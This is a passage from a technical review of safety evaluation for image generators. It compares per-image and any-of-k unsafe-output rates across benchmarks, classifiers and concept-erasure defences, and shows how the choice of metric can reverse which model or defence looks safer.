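| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | I2P | 77.79% | 45.71% | 1.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | MM-SafetyBench | 66.47% | 26.56% | 2.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | MMA | 64.28% | 23.15% | 2.78 |
| PixArt | I2P | 66.38% | 42.57% | 1.56 |
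| PixArt | MM-SafetyBench | 61.12% | 34.30% | 1.78 |
| PixArt | MMA | 51.17% | 21.83% | 2.34 |
| Qwen-Image | I2P | 75.73% | 41.66% | 1.82 |
| Qwen-Image | MM-SafetyBench | 86.07% | 37.04% | 2.32 |
| Qwen-Image | MMA | 70.48% | 25.51% | 2.76 |

FLUX.1 Dev has the largest multiplier on all three sets, and PixArt has the smallest. Some of the differences between generators come from how their unsafe images are spread over the prompts. PixArt and Qwen-Image both have a per-image rate of about 42% on I2P, but Qwen-Image produced unsafe images for 76% of the prompts, compared with 66% for PixArt. Among prompts with at least one unsafe image, Qwen-Image averaged 5.5 unsafe images out of ten and PixArt averaged 6.4.

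The unusual settings may have changed all of these rates. FLUX.1 Dev made images of only 256 by 256 pixels. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the paper gives 512 pixels in one place and 256 in another. PixArt was built for 1024 pixels, as its full name indicates, but it may have run at a lower resolution, because the paper says that all the generators shared one configuration unless stated otherwise. NudeNet enlarges each image until the shorter side is 800 pixels, so it would have enlarged a 256-pixel image about threefold.

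Low resolution could lower the rates if it garbles more images, because classifiers tend to label such images safe. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's moderation classifier on damaged images that seven generators had made from unsafe prompts, and it labelled 99.4% of them safe. They did not vary the resolution, so their result doesn't show how many images were garbled at 256 pixels.

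Neighbouring prompts also shared most of their seeds, which adds noise to the rates but no bias. The 47,030 I2P images for one generator used only 4,712 different seeds.

### Where the gap is widest

The gap varies more between categories than between whole prompt sets. The next table lists the 13 categories of MM-SafetyBench, ordered by FLUX.1 Dev's per-image rate. The last three columns give only the multipliers for the other generators.

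| Category | FLUX.1 Dev, per-image | FLUX.1 Dev, any-of-10 | FLUX.1 Dev, multiplier | SD 3.5 Large | PixArt | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal opinion | 2.85% | 20.63% | 7.2 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Economic harm | 2.87% | 20.00% | 7.0 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Financial advice | 4.43% | 26.99% | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Political lobbying | 5.75% | 34.09% | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Privacy violation | 7.19% | 25.19% | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
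| Fraud | 11.23% | 46.58% | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Malware generation | 12.50% | 53.66% | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Sex | 12.94% | 62.50% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Government decision | 13.48% | 48.51% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Illegal activity | 19.07% | 48.94% | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Health consultation | 20.18% | 58.49% | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Physical harm | 28.06% | 59.86% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
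| Hate speech | 32.58% | 68.21% | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

For FLUX.1 Dev, fewer than 3% of the images for legal-opinion and economic-harm prompts were unsafe, but about a fifth of these prompts produced at least one unsafe image. In both categories, those prompts typically produced one or two unsafe images out of ten.

These sevenfold gaps are based on very few unsafe images. The benchmark has 130 legal-opinion prompts and 122 economic-harm prompts, so the per-image rates correspond to 37 unsafe images out of 1,300 and 35 out of 1,220. A few mistaken flags could change both rates noticeably.

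Some of these 72 images may also have been harmless. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions that a chatbot should not answer. They note that the key phrases in the legal, financial and health questions are typically not harmful, and that the danger is that a model will give advice outside its expertise. An image generator doesn't give advice, and a picture of a courtroom is harmless. Xue and colleagues suggest the opposite error, that rates in niche categories may be low because the classifiers fail to recognise the harm.

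The widest gaps in percentage points are not where the multipliers are largest. Qwen-Image produced at least one unsafe image for 79.09% of the economic-harm prompts, but 18.20% of all its images for those prompts were unsafe. The rates differ by 61 points, or a factor of 4.3. For FLUX.1 Dev in the same category, the difference is only 17 points, but the multiplier is 7.0. A multiplier measures the relative gap, so it can be large even when both rates are small.

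The differences between the seven I2P categories are smaller:

| Category | FLUX.1 Dev, per-image | FLUX.1 Dev, any-of-10 | FLUX.1 Dev, multiplier | SD 3.5 Large | PixArt | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 16.49% | 44.56% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Harassment | 21.24% | 48.79% | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Illegal activity | 22.56% | 55.26% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Violence | 23.65% | 51.96% | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
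| Hate | 25.80% | 57.14% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Self-harm | 29.00% | 59.43% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Shocking | 35.67% | 65.74% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Sexual prompts had the lowest per-image rate of the seven categories and the largest multiplier for all four generators.

In all three prompt sets, the published any-of-10 rates seem to cover fewer prompts than the per-image rates do. With 1,000 MMA prompts, for example, an any-of-10 rate could be 46.3% or 46.4% but not the published 46.34%. Similarly, no whole number of prompts out of the 4,703 in I2P gives 77.79%. The four published rates for economic harm all fit a total of 110 prompts, not 122 (22 out of 110 is 20.00%), and those for legal opinion fit 126, not 130.

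The evaluation may have treated prompts with identical wording as one prompt. A merged prompt would then have at least 20 images, instead of ten, that could make it count as affected. The effect on the two widest gaps is modest. If 22 of all 122 economic-harm prompts were affected, the any-of-10 rate would be 18.0% and the multiplier 6.3. The "sex" category is less reliable because its rates fit only 72 of the benchmark's 109 prompts.

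### Five generators with five images per prompt

Many newer generators trade some image quality for speed through few-step distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a slower "teacher" model. The teacher removes noise in dozens of small steps, while the student needs only one to four. Ziv and Sharif (2026) asked in *Haste Makes Waste?* whether the students are also less safe than their teachers.

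They tested two full-step generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with 28 steps and FLUX Dev with 50, and three few-step generators with four steps each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo is a student of the Large version. They trained FLUX SCFM themselves as a student of FLUX Dev, using shortcut consistency flow matching. The third few-step generator is FLUX Schnell, whose teacher is not public.

The 1,000 prompts were randomly selected from NSFW-56k, a collection of sexual prompts that the paper reports is much more explicit than I2P. Each generator made five images per prompt. NudeNet and SD-Checker classified the same images separately, and NudeNet flagged an image if it detected exposed buttocks, genitals, an anus or a female breast with a confidence of at least 0.2. The paper calls the any-of-5 rates "NudeNet@5" and "SD-Checker@5".

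| Generator | NudeNet, per-image | NudeNet, any-of-5 | Multiplier | SD-Checker, per-image | SD-Checker, any-of-5 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 24.3% | 52.4% | 2.15 | 54.2% | 81.5% | 1.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 32.3% | 58.7% | 1.82 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 1.30 |
| FLUX Dev | 25.6% | 55.7% | 2.17 | 61.1% | 85.7% | 1.40 |
| FLUX SCFM | 32.8% | 63.9% | 1.95 | 70.7% | 90.2% | 1.28 |
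| FLUX Schnell | 23.5% | 51.9% | 2.21 | 56.2% | 80.2% | 1.43 |

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the same 5,000 images give four unsafe rates between 24.3% and 81.5%. Changing the classifier shifts the per-image rate by 30 percentage points, and the gap between the per-image and any-of-5 rates is similar.

The multipliers under SD-Checker are much smaller because it flags more than half of all images. Most prompts already have a flagged image after one or two, so further images can add little. Some of these flags may be mistakes. Leng and colleagues compared SD-Checker with human labels on 400 generated images and found that the two agreed on only 59.0%. Ziv and Sharif had no human labels for their images because annotators would have had to look at explicit material.

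The choice of rate also changes how much less safe the students appear. Under NudeNet, the per-image rate of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo is 33% higher than its teacher's, but its any-of-5 rate is 12% higher. For FLUX SCFM, the increases are 28% and 15%. Ziv and Sharif introduced the any-of-5 rates partly because few-step models may produce less varied images, which would make a prompt's five images more likely to be all safe or all unsafe. The students' smaller multipliers are consistent with this but don't prove it, since a higher per-image rate also tends to shrink the multiplier.

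They repeated the test with violent prompts from another benchmark, T2I-RiskyPrompt, and used Q16 as the classifier. The five generators had per-image rates between 54.6% and 62.3% and any-of-5 rates between 74.8% and 80.0%. The multipliers were again small, from 1.3 to 1.4.

FLUX Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large appear in both studies, but their rates are not comparable across the two. On the sexual prompts of MMA, Xue and colleagues found a per-image rate of 15.49% for FLUX Dev and 23.15% for Stable Diffusion. On NSFW-56k, NudeNet flagged slightly more images from FLUX Dev than from Stable Diffusion. The studies used different prompts, classifiers, numbers of steps and guidance scales. The guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the image, was 7.0 in the first study and 3.5 in the second.

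### Why low rates tend to have large multipliers

Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. An any-of-k rate cannot exceed 100%, so the multiplier cannot exceed 1 divided by the per-image rate. The multiplier is at most 2 if half of all images are unsafe and at most 20 if 5% are, however many images each prompt gets.

The multiplier's other limit is k, because each affected prompt has at least one unsafe image. With FLUX.1 Dev, the multiplier for legal opinion is 7.2, fairly close to the limit of 10. It would have been 10 if each unsafe image had come from a different prompt.

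In practice even evenly spread risk doesn't reach either limit, because some prompts will get two unsafe images by chance while others get none. If every prompt has the same unsafe probability m, the expected any-of-k rate is 1 − (1 − m)^k, the upper bound from the previous section. Dividing it by m gives the largest multiplier to expect:

| Per-image rate | Largest expected multiplier, k = 5 | Largest expected multiplier, k = 10 |
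|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |

When unsafe images are rare, an additional one usually comes from a prompt that had none, so both rates rise. As they become common, an additional one often comes from a prompt that already has one, which raises only the per-image rate. The largest possible ratio of the per-prompt rate to the per-image rate therefore falls as the per-image rate rises.

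A low per-image rate only makes a large multiplier possible. Ziv and Sharif also ran their three few-step generators on I2P, where the unsafe rates were far lower than on NSFW-56k:

| Generator | NudeNet, per-image | NudeNet, any-of-5 | Multiplier | SD-Checker, per-image | SD-Checker, any-of-5 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 10.6% | 2.4 | 14.0% | 27.9% | 2.0 |
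| FLUX Schnell | 4.3% | 11.3% | 2.6 | 12.8% | 29.6% | 2.3 |
| FLUX SCFM | 6.3% | 16.3% | 2.6 | 16.2% | 35.5% | 2.2 |

FLUX Schnell's per-image rate on I2P was 4.3%. If every prompt carried the same risk, its multiplier would be about 4.6, but the measured value was 2.6. On NSFW-56k its per-image rate was more than five times as high, and the multiplier was only slightly lower, at 2.2. The I2P multiplier is probably low because most I2P prompts are about subjects other than sex. NudeNet detects only nudity, so its flags are concentrated on the minority of prompts that produce it, and those prompts tend to give several unsafe images each.

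FLUX.1 Dev's legal-opinion images show the opposite pattern. Their per-image rate is 2.85%. If the risk were spread evenly across prompts, about 25% of prompts would produce at least one flagged image in 10, and the published rate is 20.63%. Apparently, almost any legal-opinion prompt could produce an occasional flag, as would also be expected if many of these flags were random classifier errors.

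Comparing multipliers from tests with different k requires similar care. The beta model in the previous section estimated FLUX.1 Dev's any-of-5 rate on I2P at 46%, which gives a multiplier of 1.9 instead of the published 2.18 for ten images. For a given generator and prompt set, the expected multiplier never falls as k grows, but a different test with a larger k can have a smaller multiplier. The run in *No Safe Dose* with 16 images per prompt had a multiplier of 2.8, while FLUX.1 Dev on MMA had 3.0 with ten images per prompt and almost the same per-image rate.

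### Ordinary prompts

All of these prompt sets contain requests chosen because they might lead to harmful output, and ordinary requests lead to it much less often. *No Safe Dose* trained models with different shares of unsafe images, and its main test gave them 9,000 adversarial prompts and 1,000 safe ones. Across all 10,000 prompts, the share of unsafe outputs ranged from 16.6% to 26.4%, but on the safe prompts it was about 1% for every model.

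At a per-image rate of 1%, the expected any-of-10 rate could be from 1% to 9.6%, depending on how the risk is spread over the prompts. A test with one image per prompt cannot narrow that range.

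## Can the choice of rate change which model or defence looks safer?

Yes, which of two generators looks safer can depend on the rate, and a defence can reduce the number of unsafe images while increasing the number of prompts that produce at least one. In most published comparisons the same option looks safer on both rates, but some of the exceptions are too large to be explained by chance.

### Generators that swap places

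Xue and colleagues tested four generators on three prompt sets, which allows 18 pairwise comparisons. In two of them, the generator with the higher any-of-10 rate has the lower per-image rate.

| Prompt set | Generator | Any-of-10 rate | Per-image rate | Unsafe images per affected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | Qwen-Image | 75.73% | 41.66% | 5.5 |
| I2P | PixArt | 66.38% | 42.57% | 6.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 66.47% | 26.56% | 4.0 |
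| MM-SafetyBench | PixArt | 61.12% | 34.30% | 5.6 |

PixArt is the safer generator by the any-of-10 rate in both pairs but the less safe one by the per-image rate, because its unsafe images come from fewer prompts. The reversal is more pronounced on MM-SafetyBench, where PixArt's per-image rate is 29% higher than Stable Diffusion's while its any-of-10 rate is five points lower.

The two rates more often give different rankings within individual categories. The order of PixArt and Stable Diffusion reverses between the two rates in seven of the 13 MM-SafetyBench categories, including fraud, hate speech and legal opinion. In two others, the models have the same any-of-10 rate but different per-image rates. In one of these, malware, both models produced at least one unsafe image for 87.80% of prompts, but 55.68% of PixArt's images were unsafe, compared with 34.55% of Stable Diffusion's. On I2P,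 Qwen-Image has the higher any-of-10 rate in all seven categories, but PixArt has the higher per-image rate in four of them.

On MMA, the set of sexual prompts, the four generators have the same order under both rates.

### When the rates must agree

If generator A's unsafe probability p is no higher than generator B's on every prompt, A's expected rate is no higher than B's under any of the definitions. The chance of at least one unsafe image among a prompt's k images, 1 − (1 − p)^k, rises with p, so each prompt adds no more to A's rate than to B's. The same holds for the at-least-half rate, because the chance that at least half of a prompt's images are unsafe also rises with p.

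This condition is stricter than it needs to be, because the rates don't depend on which prompt has which p. If A's two prompts have p = 10% and 30%, and B's have 40% and 20%, A is worse on the second prompt. All the rates still favour A, because its lower value is below B's lower value and its higher value is below B's higher value.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proves the general version for language models on reasoning problems. The metric pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so it has the same formula as the any-of-k rate, with a solved problem in place of an unsafe image. Write G(τ) for the share of prompts whose p is at least τ. If A's curve G lies on or below B's at every threshold τ, A's any-of-k rate is no higher than B's for any k. The reason is that the rate is a weighted average of the curve:

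$$A_k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

For k = 1, the weight is 1 at every threshold, and the integral is the expected unsafe probability m. For k = 10, the weight is 10 near τ = 0 and only 0.02 at τ = 50%, and half of the total weight falls on thresholds below 6.7%. The any-of-10 rate therefore depends mostly on how many prompts carry at least a small risk. A prompt with p = 90% adds almost the same amount to this rate as one with p = 50%, but it adds 1.8 times as much to the per-image rate.

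Two expected rates can disagree only if the curves cross. On MM-SafetyBench, Stable Diffusion must have more prompts above some low threshold, and PixArt more prompts above some higher one. (Curves that cross do not always produce a disagreement, since the differences may not be large enough to reverse either average.)

The order can also change with k alone. Fitting the beta model from earlier to each generator's published pair of rates gives these estimates for MM-SafetyBench:

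| Images per prompt (k) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 27% | 47% | 52% | 56% | 66% |
| PixArt | 34% | 48% | 52% | 54% | 61% |

A tester who made three images per prompt would probably have found PixArt slightly worse, and one who made five would have found Stable Diffusion slightly worse. The exact point where the ranking reverses, at four images, depends on the model, but if the published rates are accurate, the ranking has to reverse somewhere between one and ten images.

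Researchers who train language models to reason face the same problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k for a range of k up to 256, because training can raise a model's success rate on the first attempt and still reduce the share of problems it ever solves.

### A defence that lowers one rate and raises the other

SAeUron is a defence that changes a generator's internal activations while it makes an image. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites those activations as a combination of a few features. SAeUron then suppresses the features that correspond to unwanted content. Xue and colleagues compared it with ESD, two other existing defences and their own method, SafeDIG, on all of I2P. ESD is an early and widely used erasure method that retrains the generator to steer away from a concept.

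| Generator | Defence | Any-of-10 rate | Per-image rate | Unsafe images per affected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | None | 53.97% | 24.74% | 4.6 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | SAeUron | 57.31% | 21.02% | 3.7 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | ESD | 58.47% | 23.05% | 3.9 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | EraseDiff | 53.81% | 23.66% | 4.4 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | SAFREE | 61.34% | 30.06% | 4.9 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | SafeDIG | 38.01% | 11.51% | 3.0 |
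| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | None | 77.79% | 45.71% | 5.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SAeUron | 84.11% | 39.64% | 4.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | ESD | 64.81% | 35.90% | 5.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | EraseDiff | 75.30% | 45.05% | 6.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SAFREE | 67.00% | 36.76% | 5.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SafeDIG | 55.36% | 25.69% | 4.6 |

With SAeUron, FLUX.1 Dev produced roughly 1,750 fewer unsafe images over the whole benchmark, but about 160 more prompts led to at least one. Stable Diffusion also produced fewer unsafe images (about 2,850) from more prompts (about 300). On FLUX.1 Dev, SAeUron is the second-best defence by the per-image rate but worse than no defence by the any-of-10 rate. Whether ESD helps on FLUX.1 Dev also depends on which rate is used, though it lowers both rates on Stable Diffusion.

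SAeUron lowered the per-image rate but raised the any-of-10 rate in all seven I2P categories on Stable Diffusion and in six of the seven on FLUX.1 Dev. In the remaining FLUX.1 Dev category, hate, both rates rose.

SAeUron leaves fewer unsafe images but spreads them over more prompts. If it had left every prompt's p the same or lower, the condition from the previous section would have held, and the any-of-10 rate could not have risen, apart from sampling noise. So some prompts probably became more likely to produce an unsafe image, even as the average fell. For example, if a defence changes two prompts' unsafe probabilities from 90% and 0% to 40% and 20%, the expected per-image rate falls from 45% to 30%, but the any-of-10 rate rises from 50% to 94%.

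These results don't show why SAeUron has that effect. Its designers built it mainly for U-Nets, an older type of diffusion model, and Xue and colleagues adapted it to the newer transformer-based generators, so the adaptation may be partly responsible. The use of sparse autoencoders may also contribute. While developing SafeDIG, the team tested six simpler sparse-autoencoder defences on FLUX.1 Dev, and all six lowered the per-image rate but raised the any-of-10 rate, although one of the increases was only 0.3 points. SafeDIG also uses a sparse autoencoder but adds a procedure for choosing where and how to intervene, and it lowered both rates by a wide margin. Some of the additional prompts counted as unsafe could also be false positives, if the altered activations produce images that the classifiers mislabel.

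After concept erasure, prompts that look safe can still produce unsafe images. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200 nudity prompts. The study generated one image per prompt with a fixed seed, set aside the prompts that produced nudity, and generated 20 images with other seeds for each of the rest. With ESD erasure, 172 prompts passed the first test, and 7% of their later images contained nudity. Using the bounds on the any-of-k rate, we would expect between 7% and 77% of those prompts to produce nudity at least once in 20 images.

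That experiment shows how a defended generator can pose a small risk on many prompts. But it doesn't explain SAeUron's results, because ESD cut the number of images with nudity from about 3,400 to 510 out of 4,000, and nothing in the published totals suggests that it made any prompt riskier.

### How large a benefit looks

A defence that lowers both rates can look much more effective under one than the other. Ziv and Sharif developed DICE, an erasure method for few-step generators. It trains a small add-on to the generator's weights to suppress a concept, with a penalty for changing the generator's behaviour more than necessary. They tested it on the same 1,000 sexual prompts they had used for the undefended generators, again generating five images per prompt.

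| Generator | Classifier | Per-image rate | Reduced by a factor of | Any-of-5 rate | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | NudeNet | 32.3% → 3.2% | 10.0 | 58.7% → 12.3% | 4.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | SD-Checker | 66.5% → 43.1% | 1.5 | 86.7% → 75.3% | 1.2 |
| FLUX Schnell | NudeNet | 23.5% → 4.6% | 5.1 | 51.9% → 17.0% | 3.1 |
| FLUX Schnell | SD-Checker | 56.2% → 26.9% | 2.1 | 80.2% → 56.8% | 1.4 |
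| FLUX SCFM | NudeNet | 32.8% → 5.3% | 6.2 | 63.9% → 18.9% | 3.4 |
| FLUX SCFM | SD-Checker | 70.7% → 42.2% | 1.7 | 90.2% → 75.9% | 1.2 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, DICE reduced the number of images flagged by NudeNet by nine-tenths, but one prompt in eight still produced at least one flagged image in five attempts. Among prompts that produced at least one flagged image, the average number flagged out of five fell from 2.8 without DICE to 1.3 with it.

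The factor is smaller for the any-of-5 rate in every row, and arithmetic accounts for at least some of this. Suppose a defence multiplies every prompt's p by the same fraction c. The per-image rate then falls to c times its old value, but the any-of-k rate falls less, because g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave:

$$g(cp)\;\ge\;c\,g(p)\qquad\text{for }0\le c\le 1$$

For instance, if a prompt's p drops from 50% to 5%, its chance of producing at least one unsafe image in five falls from 97% to 23%. The risk per image falls tenfold, but the risk over five images falls only about fourfold. By contrast, a filter that refused a random nine-tenths of all prompts would be expected to cut both rates tenfold, if the tester counts refusals as safe, because it would leave p unchanged for the remaining prompts.

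Either rate can show the larger drop when the change is measured in percentage points. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo under NudeNet, DICE lowered the per-image rate by 29 points and the any-of-5 rate by 46. Under SD-Checker, it lowered the per-image rate by 23 points and the any-of-5 rate by 11. A claim that a defence "halves unsafe generation" or "cuts it by 30 points" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rate and classifier were used and what the starting value was.

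DICE's results on violent prompts and SafeDIG's results on I2P follow the same pattern, with a larger relative reduction per image than per prompt. With Q16 as the classifier, DICE cut Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo's per-image rate of violent content by a factor of 2.5 and its any-of-5 rate by a factor of 1.6. SafeDIG cut FLUX.1 Dev's per-image rate by 53% and its any-of-10 rate by 30%, although the two reductions were close in percentage points, at 13 and 16 respectively.

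### Which reversals exceed sampling noise

A reversal requires two differences in opposite directions, and either could have arisen by chance from the choice of prompts and seeds. The usual check compares a difference with its standard error, which is how much the difference would typically vary if the tester used new prompts of the same kind. Chance alone seldom produces a difference larger than about two standard errors.

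Since both generators answer the same prompts, the calculation should compare them prompt by prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula. If d_i is the difference between the two generators' scores on prompt i, and d̄ is the average difference,

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

For the per-image rate, a prompt's score is the fraction of its images that are unsafe. For the any-of-k rate, the score is 1 if at least one of the prompt's k images is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Using one score per prompt also avoids treating ten images from one prompt as ten independent pieces of evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors for language-model tests could more than triple once the calculation accounted for related questions.

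The published tables don't give scores for individual prompts, but we can still calculate an upper bound on the standard error of each difference. A score between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), which gives the bound if the two generators' results are unrelated. If prompts that are risky for one generator tend to be risky for the other, as seems likely, the true standard error is smaller. The table gives each difference as a multiple of the upper bound, so the real multiples are probably higher.

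| Comparison | Per-image difference | In standard errors | Any-of-k difference | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and PixArt, MM-SafetyBench | 7.7 points | 4.9 | 5.4 points | 3.2 |
| Qwen-Image and PixArt, I2P | 0.9 points | 0.9 | 9.4 points | 10 |
| SAeUron and no defence, FLUX.1 Dev | 3.7 points | 4.3 | 3.3 points | 3.3 |
| SAeUron and no defence, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 6.1 points | 6.0 | 6.3 points | 7.8 |
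| ESD and no defence, FLUX.1 Dev | 1.7 points | 1.9 | 4.5 points | 4.4 |
| EraseAnything and no defence, FLUX Schnell, SD-Checker | 3.6 points | 1.6 | 1.0 point | 0.6 |
| DICE and ESD, FLUX SCFM, SD-Checker | 4.1 points | 1.8 | 1.9 points | 1.0 |

The swap on MM-SafetyBench and both SAeUron results pass by a wide margin. These figures leave out any extra noise from seeds shared between neighbouring prompts, but that noise would have to be large to overturn the results.

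The evidence only partly supports the I2P swap between Qwen-Image and PixArt. Qwen-Image clearly produces unsafe images for more prompts, but the 0.9-point difference in the per-image rate could vanish or change sign on another set of similar prompts. The difference would more likely survive a rerun of the same I2P prompts with new seeds, because the choice of prompts then adds no noise and the difference is at least 2.8 standard errors, if the images are independent. The most cautious reading is that the two generators have about the same per-image rate.

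EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for newer generators such as FLUX, lowered SD-Checker's per-image rate on FLUX Schnell from 56.2% to 52.6% but raised the any-of-5 rate from 80.2% to 81.2%. That rise is ten prompts in a thousand, which is not good evidence that the method did harm. If n prompts changed between having a flagged image and having none, each equally likely to go either way, the net change would have a standard deviation of √n. A net change of ten would then be at least two standard deviations only if 25 or fewer prompts had changed, which would be very few for a method that reduced the number of flagged images by about 180. Under NudeNet, both rates fell.

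The order of DICE and ESD on FLUX SCFM also depends on the rate. Under SD-Checker, DICE has the lower per-image rate (42.2% against 46.3%) and ESD has the lower any-of-5 rate (74.0% against 75.9%), but neither difference reaches two standard errors on the cautious calculation. Ziv and Sharif report 46 comparisons with an undefended generator across all the erasure methods, generators and both nudity classifiers. The difference changes sign between the two rates in only two of them, both involving EraseAnything and SD-Checker. In one of these two, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the any-of-5 difference is three prompts.

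Testers who have the full flag table can check for a reversal at every k. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) describes two tests for doing this with language models. The first checks whether one model is worse at at least one k up to some maximum, which doesn't establish a reversal because a model that is worse at every k would also pass. The second test establishes a reversal by requiring simultaneous evidence that the model is better at some smaller k and worse at some larger one.

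Small tests rarely meet that standard. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested a language model on 50 harmful questions phrased in the past tense, asking each one three times with STELLA, a research agent built on top of the model, and three times without it. With STELLA, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 26.7% to 22.7% (six fewer of 150 answers), while the share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose from 36% to 40% (two more of 50 questions).

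The order of two defences can also flip between tests that use the same rate, because one test has too few images. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) modified several erasure methods by training them on starting noise chosen to bring the erased concept back. They gave 200 nudity prompts to each version of the generator SD-Turbo. With one fixed seed, the modified version of a method called AGE produced 15 explicit images and the standard version 13. With 20 seeds per prompt, the modified version produced 308 out of 4,000 and the standard version 374. For another method, EAP, the modified version also did worse with one seed (14 explicit images against 12) but better with 20 (168 against 297).

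## Do papers that use the same metric name measure the same thing?

Papers that use the same metric name often measure different things. One paper uses "expected maximum inappropriateness" for a percentage of images, and another uses it for a classifier's score. "Attack success rate" can refer to single images, the best of several tries, or an average over several generators.

### Inappropriate probability

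Schramowski and colleagues introduced this name with I2P, using it for the per-image rate over their ten images per prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an overall rate of 39%, and its rates for individual categories ranged from 34% to 52%.

In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) use the same name for a test with one image per prompt. Their defence is a small network that adjusts the generator's denoising steps and is rewarded in training when the images become safer. They tested it on 647 I2P prompts, 100 from each category except hate, which had only 47 left after they picked the training prompts.

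With the same generator, prompts and classifier, one image per prompt estimates the same m as ten, but less precisely. For 647 prompts and a rate of 41%, the standard error from the choice of seeds alone is at most 1.9 percentage points with one image per prompt and 0.6 with ten. Han and Lee report 0.21 for their own defence on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the main results and 0.19 in a later table, a difference that could easily arise between two runs with different seeds.

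A test with one image per prompt also can't show how the risk is spread across prompts. With ten images per prompt, evaluators can calculate any-of-k rates for k up to 10.

The two papers also flag images by different rules. Schramowski and colleagues need only one classifier to mark an image as unsafe. Han and Lee compute a weighted average of two scores, 40% from NudeNet and 60% from OpenAI's moderation classifier, and flag the image if the result exceeds 0.5. If NudeNet gives an image the maximum score of 1 and the moderation classifier gives it 0.1, the average is 0.46 and the image counts as safe.

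The results for undefended generators are still close, at 0.39 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the older paper and 0.41 for version 1.5 in the newer one. They differ much more for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which its inventors measured at 0.09 and Han and Lee measured at 0.23.

Seed noise can't explain the 14-point gap, which is about eight standard errors. The mix of categories can't explain it either, because the original rate was at most 14% in any category. The flagging rule is also unlikely to be the cause, since Han and Lee got 0.25 when they repeated the test with Q16 alone, which should flag no more images than Q16 and NudeNet together. That leaves differences in the generator version, the sampling method, the particular prompts or the way each team ran the defence. The published descriptions aren't enough to tell which of these mattered.

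### Expected maximum inappropriateness

In its original form, this measure is the average highest row fraction among 25 random prompts. Schramowski and colleagues interpret their 96% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to mean that a user who tries 25 prompts should expect at least one batch of images in which 96% are inappropriate.

The measure depends almost entirely on the worst prompts in the list. In about half of all draws, the highest fraction comes from the top 2.7% of prompts, because the chance that all 25 prompts fall outside that group is 0.973²⁵. If a tenth of the prompts always gave unsafe images, 93% of draws would include at least one of them, so the measure would be at least 93% however safe the other prompts were.

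The measure also depends on how many prompts the tester includes in each draw, since a larger draw is more likely to include a very bad prompt. Schramowski and colleagues plotted it for draws of up to 200 prompts. With their strongest defence, it stayed at or below 50% for sexual prompts but approached 100% for shocking ones. They attributed much of the result for shocking prompts to false alarms by Q16. The main paper gives only the figures for 25 prompts.

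The other choice is the number of images per prompt. Suppose every prompt has p = 10%, so that no prompt is worse than any other. Chance still makes some row fractions higher than others, and the fewer images there are, the more they vary:

| Images per prompt | Expected maximum over 25 prompts, if every p is 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | about 16% |

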